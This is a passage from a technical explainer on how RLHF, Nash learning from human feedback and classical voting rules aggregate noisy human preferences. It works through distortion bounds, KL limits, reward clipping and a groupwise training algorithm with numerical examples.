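| Welfare or win rate | | 0.09998 | 0.00018 | 0.99982 | 0.0214% | 0.0227% |

The minority's share is 4e^(−10), or about 0.01816%, so the welfare of a is about 551 times that of b (0.09998/0.0001816). Yet b beats c slightly more often than a does.

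If annotators compared a and b directly, the majority would pick a 73% of the time. But the majority picks c nearly every time over either brief answer, so its preference for a adds only 0.0078 percentage points to a's win rate against c. A minority user picks b over c 50 points more often than a over c. Weighted by the minority's tiny share, that difference adds 0.0091 points to b's win rate, enough to put b ahead.

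For this to decide the rewards, comparisons with c must outweigh the direct comparisons between a and b, most of which a wins. If a and b are equally common, b gets the higher Borda score only when c is more than about 36,000 times as common as either of them. If c is a million times as common, its fitted reward is 8.4 above b's, and b's is 0.056 above a's.

Now suppose the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c, and the KL limit is 1. If c is rare enough, no permitted policy can give it enough probability to matter, so the choice is effectively between a and b. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, while the best permitted policy moves nearly all of it to a. RLHF lowers welfare from about 0.05 to 0.00018, so users would have been about 275 times better off without preference training.

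Without the KL limit, RLHF would choose c, which has almost the highest welfare possible. It would still have ranked a and b in the wrong order, but that mistake would not have reduced welfare.

The reward model also has a very low average error, the usual measure of its quality, because it badly mispredicts only the pair of a and b, which makes up two in a trillion comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls the general problem error-regret mismatch. A low average error guarantees accurate rewards only where the training data have good coverage, and optimisation can move the policy to where coverage is poor.

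### How fast the loss grows

The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a somewhat larger minority, with a share of 10/(10 + e^β), or 0.045% of users at β = 10. This lowers the loss to a factor of 220, but c now has to be only about 3,100 times as common as a. The proof uses at least 4e^β equally common copies of c, about 88,000 at β = 10, instead of one very common response. The majority values a at 1/β, while the minority's share shrinks exponentially as β grows, so the ratio of a's value to the minority's share grows exponentially.

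The ratio becomes even larger if the majority values a less, because a smaller minority is then enough to put b ahead. As the value of a approaches 0, the loss approaches

(e^β − e^(−β))/(2β)

This is a lower bound on RLHF's distortion under a KL limit, and it compares as follows with the earlier results.

| β | Optimal factor D* | RLHF without a KL limit: at most | RLHF with a KL limit: at least |
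|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 1,101 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12 million |

In every row, RLHF's worst case is worse with a limit than without one. The difference is negligible when choices are very noisy and very large when they are reliable. But as in the coin-toss population, the most extreme ratios come from responses that are worth little.

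The large numbers also depend on unlimited data. In the version with β = 10 and c a million times as common, the win rates of a and b against c differ by about 0.0013 percentage points. Developers would need more than a trillion comparisons on this one prompt before that difference exceeded its standard error. With far fewer comparisons, a or b would get the higher reward largely by chance, and the expected loss would be close to a factor of 2.

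A more moderate version of the example needs much less data. At β = 4.6, suppose the majority values a at 0.22 and the minority is 4% of users. Then a has welfare 0.21 and b has 0.04, a ratio of 5.2. RLHF prefers b once c is about 115 times as common as a. If c is much more common than that, about 7,000 comparisons of each brief answer with c reduce the standard error to the size of the difference, which is still a lot for one prompt but no longer absurd.

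### When the two responses in a pair are not independent

So far, the two responses annotators compare have been independent draws from μ. If developers choose pairs in some other way, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β, even without a binding KL limit. They build a chain of responses for three equal groups, starting with one that everybody values at 1/3. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that liked the previous one most, and each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. At β = 4.6, the second response is worth 0, 0.49 and 0.49, so average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.326, yet the new response wins 50.7% of comparisons with the old one. If annotators nearly always compare neighbours in the chain, fitted rewards rise at every step while average utility falls towards 0, and RLHF picks the last response.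 The same could happen on LM Arena's leaderboard, because the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. If it mainly compares newcomers with current leaders, which are neighbours in the chain, then in the worst case another chatbot could be more useful than the top-ranked one by an arbitrarily large factor. This doesn't show that the actual ranking is wrong, since a long chain also requires user preferences that shift in this way, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether adaptive sampling makes real leaderboards worse.

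### The reply: blame the mismatch

Gölz and colleagues note that their exponential result relies on a large difference between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. They left open what happens when the two are the same. That question was difficult because, under a KL limit, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

Oko and colleagues took up this question in 2026. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log ratio between the probabilities that μ and the reference policy give to the same response. For instance, if no response is more than 20 times as likely under one as under the other, B can be ln 20, or about 3.0. For RLHF with reward clipping, they derive tight upper and lower bounds on distortion across several ranges of KL strength. In a range they describe as representative, distortion is of order βB, apart from logarithmic factors. When μ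 equals the reference policy, it is of order β.

A loss bound proportional to β is compatible with a loss that grows exponentially with β, because the bound is also proportional to the mismatch B, which can itself grow exponentially. In the three-response example, the proof of the exponential bound gives c a reference probability below e^(−2e^β) to make it irrelevant under every permitted policy. Annotators see c almost all the time, so B must exceed 2e^β, which is about 44,000 at β = 10. The product βB is then above 440,000, far more than the loss of 551.

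B is large in the example almost entirely because of c. If c is a million times as common as a and b, annotators see a and b about once in a million draws each, while the reference policy produces each of them half the time, so the log ratio for each is only 13.

A reference probability of e^(−44,000) is implausibly small, so the next table shows what RLHF loses when c's reference probability is larger but still very small. The KL limit is still 1, and c is still a million times as common as a or b in the comparisons. The table uses the 4% minority for β = 4.6 and the 0.018% minority for β = 10, without clipping.

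| Reference probability of c | B | Loss at β = 4.6 | Loss at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 14 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| about 10^(−43) | 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| about 10^(−434) | 1,000 | 5.2 | 157 |
| approaching 0 | unlimited | 5.2 | 551 |

RLHF does well when c has a reference probability of one in a million. It uses most of its KL limit to raise c to between 9% and 10%, which is a good use because c is the best response. It acts on the difference between a and b only when raising c would use too much of the limit. At β = 10, c's reward is 8.4 above b's, while b's is just 0.056 above a's, so c's reference probability has to be almost zero before RLHF stops raising c. At β = 4.6, b's lead over a is larger relative to c's lead over b, and RLHF already loses a factor of 3.6 when B = 100.

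These losses come from one family of examples, and the worst case for a given B may be higher. But they support Oko and colleagues' view, in their lay summary, that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

### What clipping does

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* describes reward clipping as truncating the fitted rewards before developers optimise the policy. A simple form of it would fix the example at β = 10. Suppose, for illustration, that developers raise every reward more than 5 below the highest to exactly 5 below. Responses a and b were 8.4 below c, so they now have equal rewards, and RLHF no longer moves probability from one to the other. If c is vanishingly rare, the trained policy still gives each about half the time and loses a factor of 2 instead of 551.

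Clipping helps here because the difference it discards was misleading, but it would also discard a correct one. If ten responses tied at the floor, all equally likely under the reference policy, and only a had any value, RLHF would leave a with a probability of one tenth. A policy that always chose a would satisfy a KL limit of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the loss would be a factor of 10. So clipping cannot remove the loss altogether when the mismatch is large.

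The distortion bound for clipped RLHF does not automatically extend to DPO, which matches unclipped RLHF and has no separate reward for developers to clip. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward, the scaled log ratio between the trained and reference policies, tends to overfit in practice and drift towards infinite size, sometimes driving even the probability of preferred responses to zero. It proposes training the policy so that its implicit reward matches an explicit reward model. Developers could in principle clip that model first, but someone would still need to prove the distortion bound for this variant.

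*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies a different kind of clipping, in which pipelines cap the log ratios used to compute the KL penalty. This changes how strongly training holds the policy near the reference but does not change the rewards. It also introduces a bias that collecting more data does not remove, and the bias is large when the policy often produces responses with extreme log ratios.

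### What the result without mismatch guarantees

If annotators in the example saw responses drawn from the reference policy, half of all comparisons would be between a and b. Response a would win 73% of them, so its fitted reward would be about 1 higher than b's, and RLHF would move towards a. Users could always have provided this information, and it was missing from the original data only because of which pairs were chosen.

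The general result in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, β is at least 1, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Under these conditions, RLHF with clipping keeps at least a constant times 1/β of the best welfare possible within the limit. When each user answers once, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the smallest factor of loss that any method can guarantee also grows like β/2.

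The constant in the order-β bound matters a good deal at realistic noise levels, however. At β = 4.6, the optimal factor is 2.34, while a bound of 2β would be 9.2 and a bound of 10β would be 46. The result therefore rules out the exponential collapse but does not establish that RLHF is close to optimal for a particular β. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about β for large β, from the case without a binding limit, still applies to ordinary RLHF when the two distributions match. In that case, a gap of about a factor of 2 remains between RLHF and the optimum.

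### How large is the mismatch in real pipelines?

The mismatch is smallest when developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train. InstructGPT came fairly close, using a mix of responses from the reference policy and later versions. If the reference policy supplies 80% of the responses and a later version supplies the other 20%, every response appears in the comparisons at least 80% as often as under the reference policy. A response that the later version gives 100 times as often as the reference policy would be 0.8 + 0.2 · 100 = 20.8 times as common in the comparisons, which is a log ratio of 3.0. If no response exceeds that, B is about 3.

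Older data sets and comparisons of other companies' models can have a much larger B, because log ratios add up over the tokens of a response. If each token of a 200-token answer is on average half as likely under the reference policy as under the model that wrote it, the answer's log ratio is 200 · ln 2, or about 139. Two models with fairly similar styles could easily differ by that much on some answers. B could be even larger, because it must cover the most extreme response. A guarantee of order βB would then ensure only well under 1% of the achievable welfare.

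This probably overstates the danger. Users do not care about every difference in wording, and a model that would never produce one particular text may often produce a paraphrase. In the three-response example, developers could treat all equally valued versions of c as one response and add up their probabilities. The total under the reference policy might then be one in a million rather than 10^(−43), and the loss would be small. The more worrying case is data about answers that the model cannot produce in any wording, such as correct solutions to problems far beyond its ability. Comparisons with those answers would then determine the rewards of the mediocre answers the model has to choose from.

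Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as training proceeds. In one protocol from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, they sample the first response of each pair from the current policy and draw the second uniformly from the remaining responses. This concentrates comparisons on responses that users are likely to receive, which would have exposed the mistake about a and b. But it does not meet the condition for the result without mismatch, since neither response comes from the original reference policy and the two draws depend on each other. For language models, a uniform draw from all possible texts would be useless, so developers would need to draw from a shortlist.

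Sampling both responses from the current policy creates another mismatch if the reference policy stays fixed. With a KL weight of λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 3 shifts the odds between two responses by a factor of e^30, so at least one of their log ratios must reach 15 in magnitude. Developers could avoid this by resetting the reference to the current model at the start of each round. The guarantee would then apply to each round separately, relative to the best policy near that round's starting model, and losses could still accumulate across rounds.

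A reward model can also be unreliable when the prompts differ, even if every response came from the right model. For example, one trained on coding questions might be unreliable on medical ones. The distortion results fix one prompt, whereas *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates mismatch in prompts from mismatch in policies. Training also moves the policy away from the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons, for which accurate predictions on the original data guarantee little. The analysis with B avoids this problem by assuming unlimited comparisons, which give even the rarest response an accurate win rate.

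How far training moves the model depends on the KL penalty, which varies in practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers originally adjusted the penalty during training with a feedback controller, while a public run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 set it to zero. In that run, the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated as the reward increased. The reward was based on answers that a program could check, so there was no human disagreement to aggregate. In preference training, removing the penalty would make c reachable again and the exponential example would no longer apply, but it would also let the policy exploit errors in the reward model on texts that no annotator has seen.

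## Which aggregation rules guarantee the smallest loss?

RLHF's largest losses arise because it gives each response a single reward. In the example with one thorough and two brief answers, comparisons with the thorough answer determined the rewards of the brief ones, although users who compared the brief answers directly mostly chose the better one. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the win rate of every pair of responses instead of rewards, and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average.

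### A cycle of three responses

Suppose three groups of users value three responses as follows, with β = 4.6.

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group 3 | 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare | | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

Response a wins 59% of its comparisons with b, b wins 68% against c, and c wins 55% against a. Each user's preferences are consistent, but the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so every response a developer could pick loses to another one. No set of rewards can reproduce the cycle, because a's reward would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's.

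Suppose two players each choose a response in a game. The first player's payoff is the margin, meaning the win rate of their response minus that of the other player's. Response a has a margin of 0.188 over b, b has 0.368 over c, and c has 0.098 over a. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same options. A player who always chose the same response would lose to an opponent who knew this, but choosing by lottery can avoid that.

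In a three-way cycle, the unbeatable lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the probabilities are 56.2% for a, 15.0% for b and 28.8% for c. Against an opponent who always plays b, the lottery gains 0.562 · 0.188 on average from drawing a and loses 0.288 · 0.368 from drawing c. Both products are about 0.106, so the gain and loss cancel. They also cancel against an opponent who always plays a or always plays c.

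This is a maximal lottery. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Fishburn first studied it in depth in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. They add that exact copies of a response do no harm, but near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

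NLHF applies the idea to training. Developers fit a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often the first one wins. They then search for the policy with the highest worst-case average margin against any permitted opponent. For a single prompt with no KL limit, that policy is a maximal lottery.

### Why NLHF attains the optimal factor

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is at most D*(β), using the linearisation lemma only once. Let π be the NLHF policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest welfare.

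1. The game has value zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a best average margin that the first player can guarantee, and the second player can hold the first to it. Since the players have the same options, anything one can guarantee, the other can too. They cannot both guarantee a positive margin, because their margins add up to zero. So π wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy.
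2. The policy π* is itself permitted, so π wins at least half its comparisons against π*.
3. By the lemma, the win rate of x over y exceeds 1/2 by at most β(L · W(x) − ℓ · W(y)). Averaging over x drawn from π and y drawn from π* gives 0 ≤ β(L · W(π) − ℓ · W(π*)). Hence W(π*) is at most L/ℓ times W(π), and L/ℓ is D*(β).

When each user answers once, no rule can guarantee a smaller loss. The proof for Borda needed more steps because Borda scores compare the winner with the best response only through their results against other responses.

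In the cycle, the lottery has a welfare of 0.50 and the best response has 0.55, so the loss is a factor of 1.10.

### What the proof leaves free

The bound does not depend on the comparison distribution μ, because the game uses each pair's win rate separately. Annotators can see some pairs far more often than others, as long as they sometimes see every pair. The bound therefore holds even when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, a setting where RLHF's distortion is unbounded.

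The KL limit doesn't break the guarantee either, because both players face the same limit and π* satisfies it by definition. Gölz and colleagues point out that the proof requires only that the set of permitted policies is closed and that it is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Other limits with these properties, such as one on χ² divergence, give the same guarantee. Convexity is essential because if a policy had to give the same response every time, the cycle would have no unbeaten policy.

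In the population where RLHF loses a factor of 551 at β = 10, the thorough answer is unavailable, so NLHF in effect chooses between the two brief answers. It chooses the better one, which wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

That result assumes unlimited data, however. With finite data, a lopsided comparison distribution can leave NLHF without the comparisons it needs. In that example, only two in a trillion comparisons are between the two brief answers, so developers would need about 500 billion comparisons to expect a single one. In the milder version at β = 4.6, where the thorough answer is 115 times as common as either brief one, about one comparison in 7,000 is between the brief answers. In the finite-sample guarantee that Gölz and colleagues give for NLHF, the error grows as the rarest response becomes rarer.

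Training usually uses a KL penalty rather than a KL limit. Each player's payoff then falls by λ times their own policy's divergence from the reference policy and rises by λ times the opponent's. The game is still symmetric, so its value is still zero, and the NLHF policy's payoff against any opponent is at least zero. Its margin over an opponent is therefore at least λ times the amount by which its divergence exceeds the opponent's. That amount is zero or more when the opponent is no further from the reference policy, so the third step of the proof still applies. Penalised NLHF therefore keeps at least 1/D* of the best welfare available from any policy that diverges no more than its own.

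### The other rules under noisy choice

Alipour and Goyal work out how older voting rules perform when voters submit noisy rankings. In their model, a voter picks the first-place alternative with probability proportional to e^(βu), then picks second place from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. The other assumptions are the same as for NLHF.

| Rule | Exact rankings, unit-sum utilities | Noisy rankings: at most | Noisy rankings: at least | Weakness in the bad case |
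|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | no limit | D* | D* | weak preferences have too much influence |
| Borda | no limit | 2D* | about β | results depend on which other responses are common |
| Copeland | no limit | 2D* | about β | narrow and clear majorities count the same |
| Plurality | order m² | the smaller of e^(2β)/β and m · e^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1 | about half the smaller of e^β and m | similar responses split the vote |
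| Plurality Veto | no limit | no bound proved | β · ln(m)/6 | last places count heavily |
| Pruned Plurality Veto | order m² | no bound proved | β · ln(m)/6 | last places count heavily |
| Random dictatorship | order m^(3/2) | m · e^β | about m | second choices count for nothing |

The lower bounds of about β and about m hold for large β. The lower bound for the maximal lottery requires many alternatives, and the lower bounds for the veto rules require m to be large relative to β.

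**Copeland.** The proof of the upper bound resembles the one for Borda. Copeland's winner w either beats the best response v or beats some response y that beats v. In the first case, the loss is at most D*. In the second, comparing w and v against the same opponent y gives W(v) ≤ D* · W(w) + W(y). Since w beats y, W(y) is at most D* · W(w), so W(v) is at most 2D* · W(w).

Copeland counts how many contests each response wins but ignores the size of each majority, which can lead to a poor choice. Consider a slightly changed version of the three-response population on which RLHF went wrong, with groups of 18.7%, 14% and 67.3%. Response a beats c in 57% of comparisons, c beats b in 50.7%, and b beats a in 50.2%. Each response wins one contest, so all three tie and the tie-break may select c, although a has 2.8 times c's welfare. The maximal lottery uses the size of each majority. It chooses b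 with probability 87%, a with 10% and c with 3%, and loses a factor of 1.3 in welfare.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before they fit a reward. If every pair appears equally often, RLHF then follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. The two rules have the same upper bound, so taking the majority vote does not weaken the guarantee, but it discards information that a maximal lottery could use.

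Plurality elects the response with the most first places, which can be one that few users value. Suppose there are 100 responses and β = 4.6. Only 2.1% of users value response w at 1, and they value the other 99 at 0. The remaining users value w at 0 and each of the others at 1. Users in the small group rank w first only about half the time, because each of the other 99 has a small chance of coming first by mistake. Even so, w gets 1.06% of the first places, while each of the others gets just under 1%. Plurality therefore elects w, and average welfare is about 47 times lower than it would be with any other response. If the 99 are paraphrases of one good answer, language models can easily produce this situation.

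**Random dictatorship.** Suppose 99 equal-sized groups of users each value a different response at 1, everyone values one further response at 0.3, and all other utilities are 0. At β = 4.6, the shared response comes first on 2% of ballots. Random dictatorship therefore usually picks a response that about 1% of users value, and its expected welfare is 19 times lower than the shared response's.

Plurality Veto removes points from the alternatives that voters like least. With exact rankings, its distortion has no upper limit under unit-sum utilities, because two opposing camps can veto each other's favourites and leave a winner with a single first-place vote. The pruned version prevents this by first dropping alternatives with very few first-place votes.

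Pruning does not help with noise. Suppose β = 10 and there are 400 responses. Half the users value b at 0.5, six other responses at 1, and the rest at 0, with the six varying from user to user. The other half value b at 0 and everything else at 0.033. Response b has about ten times the welfare of any other, but it loses all its points because it gets only 0.15% of first places and over 0.6% of last places, mostly from users whose values barely differ between responses.

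The proved gap between the veto rules and Copeland is small, though. The lower bound of β · ln(m)/6 exceeds β only when there are more than about 400 responses, and with a million responses it is only 2.3β. The evidence against plurality is much stronger.

### Why the classical ranking reverses

With exact rankings, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries can all choose a response that everyone ranks second but that is worth nothing to anyone, as they do with b in the three-bloc election.

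Noise changes what a majority win implies. Suppose each bloc in that election values its favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. At β = 4.6, the bloc whose favourite is a picks b over a 1% of the time, while the other two blocs value both at 0 and pick each half the time. Response b wins only 34% of its comparisons against each of a, c and d, so all three rules reject it. Under noisy choice, a response needs real support to win a majority, and the lemma derives a welfare guarantee from that support.

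First places, meanwhile, become less informative as responses multiply, as they do in the metric model.

Part of the apparent reversal comes from a change of scale. Alipour and Goyal let utilities take any values between 0 and 1, whereas the classical bound of order m² for plurality assumes that each voter's utilities sum to 1. When every voter's favourite is worth 1, plurality's classical bound is m, and its lower bound with noisy comparisons, about m/2 for large β, is no worse. So the ranking of the rules changes mainly because Borda and Copeland improve, from no guarantee to one that does not depend on m.

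### What randomising adds

Copeland and Borda guarantee about twice the optimal factor. For large β, no deterministic rule that uses only rounded margins or majority winners can match the maximal lottery, because Alipour and Goyal's lower bound for such rules is about (5/8)β.

The proof uses a cycle of three responses whose rounded margins are identical. The rule cannot distinguish the three, so it elects the same one regardless of which response has which level of welfare. In one assignment, that response is the worst. The welfare of the three is roughly in the ratio 10 : 6 : 16/β, so electing the worst loses a factor of (5/8)β. A lottery that chooses each response with probability one third has a two-thirds chance of choosing one of the two better responses, so it loses a factor of less than 2.

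The rounding condition stops a deterministic rule from using the last digits of exact vote counts as a source of randomness, which would effectively make it a lottery. Alipour and Goyal leave open what the best deterministic rule can guarantee in general. For large β, the best deterministic rule that meets the rounding condition has between 1.25 and 2 times the distortion of the best randomized rule, since Copeland meets the condition.

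A developer who needs a single response can still use the maximal lottery by choosing any response to which it gives a positive probability. In direct comparison, such a response ties with the lottery, and the lottery does at least as well as the best response. The argument for Copeland then works with the lottery in the role of y, so the loss is at most 2D*, or 4.69 at β = 4.6. In the population above where the lottery gave c a 3% chance, choosing c outright gives a loss of 2.8. Similarly, in the metric model, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that every response in a maximal lottery has a distortion below 8.124, compared with 3 for the lottery itself.

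Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland would make LM Arena's leaderboard more robust than the current Bradley–Terry fit does. A site that names one top chatbot can't use a lottery directly. But with enough votes on every pair, any chatbot the maximal lottery could pick would be within a factor of 2D* of the most useful one, however the site chose which pairs to show voters.

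### Would NLHF serve users better than RLHF?

A rule with the best worst case can still do worse than another rule on some populations. In the opening cycle, b has the highest Borda score if every pair is equally common, so unconstrained RLHF picks b, the best response, and gets a welfare of 0.55. NLHF gets 0.50 and gives b the lowest probability of the three responses, because its guarantee must also cover populations that produce the same win rates but in which b is worse.

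NLHF's theoretical advantage over RLHF also depends on how developers collect comparisons. It can be exponential in β when the comparison distribution differs enormously from the reference policy. When the two match and developers clip the rewards, NLHF improves on RLHF's guarantee by at most a constant factor.

NLHF usually loses less than its worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proves a tighter bound for populations that largely agree. Let R be the average utility users would get from their own favourite responses, minus the welfare of the best permitted policy. NLHF's welfare is at most (D* − 1) · R below that of the best permitted policy. For example, if users would get 0.80 from their own favourites and the best permitted policy gives 0.75, R is 0.05. At β = 4.6, NLHF then gives at least 0.68, so the best policy's welfare is at most 1.10 times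 NLHF's. If all users share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, R is zero and NLHF is optimal. The proof uses the same lemma, but applies it to each user's shortfall from their favourite instead of to the utilities.

These guarantees assume that training finds the equilibrium. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that finding it is a min-max problem, which is harder than the single optimisation in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approach the equilibrium through self-play, training the policy against opponents drawn from its earlier versions. In the example cycle, a crude version of self-play would never settle, because the best reply to a policy that always gives a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a again.

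Falling somewhat short of the equilibrium has a limited cost. If no permitted opponent has a margin of more than ε over the trained policy, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* shows that

W(π) ≥ W(π*)/D* − 2ε/β

Suppose some opponent wins 55% of comparisons, so that ε = 0.1. At β = 4.6, the guaranteed welfare drops by 0.043. This lowers it from 0.34 to 0.30 if the best welfare is 0.8, but leaves no guarantee if the best welfare is only 0.1. The error matters more when β is small, because a narrow margin can then correspond to a large difference in welfare.

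For language models, ε is hard to check because doing so requires searching all permitted policies for the strongest opponent. The margins come from a fitted preference model, whose errors add to ε.

Published comparisons of trained models mostly don't measure welfare. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes an early summarisation experiment in which a model trained with NLHF, which optimises for winning comparisons, won 59.8% of them against the same model trained with RLHF. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also states its guarantee as a win rate, of 1/2 against any other model that gives a single output. But a win rate of 59.8% doesn't establish higher welfare. At β = 4.6, if 69% of users preferred the NLHF summaries by 0.4 in utility and 31% preferred the RLHF summaries by 1, NLHF would win 59.8% of comparisons even though its average utility would be 0.034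 lower. A higher win rate is perhaps more likely to mean higher welfare for summaries, since people may disagree less about them.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* measures welfare, but with small lotteries instead of trained language models. One of its two studies used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers simulated one comparison per person in the training data, computed an NLHF lottery under a KL limit of 0.5, and evaluated it with other participants' ratings. The simulated comparisons had no noise except random tie-breaking, a case in which D* is infinite, but the lottery still had higher average welfare than a uniform choice among the coffees. It also lowered welfare for several subgroups. The main comparison did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show which method serves users better. A direct test would train a language model both ways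 on the same comparisons and then ask users to rate how much they value each version's answers.

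## Can the guarantee hold for every group of users?

A model can maximise average utility and still give some users nothing, as in the earlier example where nine of ten users slightly prefer A and the tenth values only B. Part of the problem is that everyone gets the same lottery. Suppose half the users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 1. Any lottery shared by all users then has a welfare of 1/2, because moving probability from A to B lowers one half's utility by as much as it raises the other's. If the lottery can depend on which half a user belongs to, everyone can get their favourite, and welfare rises to 1.

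Chatbots with user accounts often have information of this kind, from custom instructions, settings or memories of earlier conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth (October 2026), shows how to use it. Their training method extends NLHF's guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list at once.

### Each group has its own benchmark

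The developer starts with a list of K groups, such as women or people over 45, and must know which of them each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. The policy can give users with different memberships different lotteries. Its distortion on group k is

W*(k) / W(k, π)

Here W(k, π) is the average utility that the group's members get from policy π. W*(k) is the highest average utility they could get if they all received the same lottery, chosen within the KL limit. Group distortion can be below 1 because the policy may treat members of a group differently. In the two-type example, if we count all users as one group, the policy that knows each user's type has a distortion of 1/2.

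Developers could run NLHF on each group separately if no user belonged to more than one. But a 50-year-old woman belongs to two of the groups above. The NLHF lotteries for those two groups may differ, and the model can use only one to answer her. Training separately for every combination of memberships would avoid the conflict, but K groups produce up to 2^K combinations. With 20 groups that is about a million, and most would contain too few users to learn from.

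Another approach, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the training loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a lower loss can still be far from the best result possible for it. If one group's members disagree so much that no policy predicts their choices well, that group has the highest loss, and the method does little to improve results for the others.

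### How the algorithm works

The algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. All the lotteries start at the reference policy, and all the weights start equal. Each training user then makes one comparison:

1. The algorithm averages the lotteries of the groups the user belongs to, giving more influence to groups with larger weights and faster learning rates. This mixture is the user's current lottery.
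2. The user compares two responses. In the active version, the algorithm draws one from the mixture and the other uniformly from the remaining responses.
3. The winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the mixture gives the winner probability p and the loser probability q, the scores are q/(p + q) and −p/(p + q), so an unexpected result moves the winner more.
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, staying within the KL limit. A group's weight rises if its lottery had a positive average score and falls if the score was negative.

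Suppose a user belongs to two groups with equal weights and learning rates. The first group's lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the second's gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Averaging the two lotteries gives 60%, 20% and 20%. If a beats b, a scores 0.25 and b scores −0.75. The first lottery's average score is then 0.8 · 0.25 − 0.1 · 0.75 = 0.125, and the second's is −0.125, so the first group's weight rises by as much as the second's falls. With a learning rate of 0.5 for the lotteries, a's probability rises from 80% to 84% in the first and from 40% to 47% in the second.

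The changes are equal and opposite because the mixture's average score is always exactly zero. A comparison therefore moves weight between groups without changing the total, although later reductions in the learning rates can raise the total very slowly. If one group's lottery kept beating the mixture among that group's members, its weight would keep growing, which the nearly fixed total does not allow. The updates to each group's lottery also stop any fixed lottery from doing much better than the group's own lottery among its members. Together, these limits prevent any permitted lottery from beating the policy by much, on average, within any group.

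After training, the model averages the mixtures from all rounds. It can do this by picking a past round at random and using that round's lotteries and weights. The algorithm does not require β, anyone's utilities or the group sizes.

### The guarantee and the data it needs

NLHF has the same unbeatable property for the population as a whole, and the linearisation lemma turns it into a welfare guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues apply the lemma within each group. With unlimited data, distortion is at most D*(β) for every group at once, which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. No method can guarantee less, because group memberships may be unrelated to what users want, in which case the coin-toss population causes the same loss as before.

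With limited data, the number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users but only logarithmically with the number of groups. Suppose there are four responses, the KL limit is 0.5 and developers use the active version. They want 95% confidence that no permitted lottery has a margin above 0.1 over the policy in any group (the margin that cost NLHF 0.043 of guaranteed welfare at β = 4.6). The theorem then requires about this many comparisons, one per user:

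| Number of groups | Smallest group's share | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 1.9 million |
| 600 | 10% | 3.8 million |
| 6 | 1% | 20 million |

Multiplying the number of groups by 100 only doubles the number of comparisons required, because each comparison updates every group the user belongs to. The number of responses, m, matters more. The requirement is proportional to m − 1 in the active version and to m(m − 1)/2 if developers choose pairs uniformly at random, so with 100 responses the active version needs a fiftieth of the data. The totals are still very large for a single prompt, although they come from a worst-case proof with generous constants.

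A guarantee for each group doesn't necessarily extend to the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user, who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second kind gets A, each group has a welfare of 1/2 and a distortion of 2, but the population has a welfare of 1/3 and a distortion of 3. This happens because the users who get A count towards both groups. Developers can avoid the problem by adding a group that contains everybody.

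### Groups whose members agree

The D*(β) guarantee holds for groups with any amount of internal disagreement. The tighter bound for populations that largely agree also applies to each group, so with unlimited data a group loses at most (D* − 1) · R. Here R is the gap between what the group's members would get from their own favourites and what they would get from the group's best permitted lottery.

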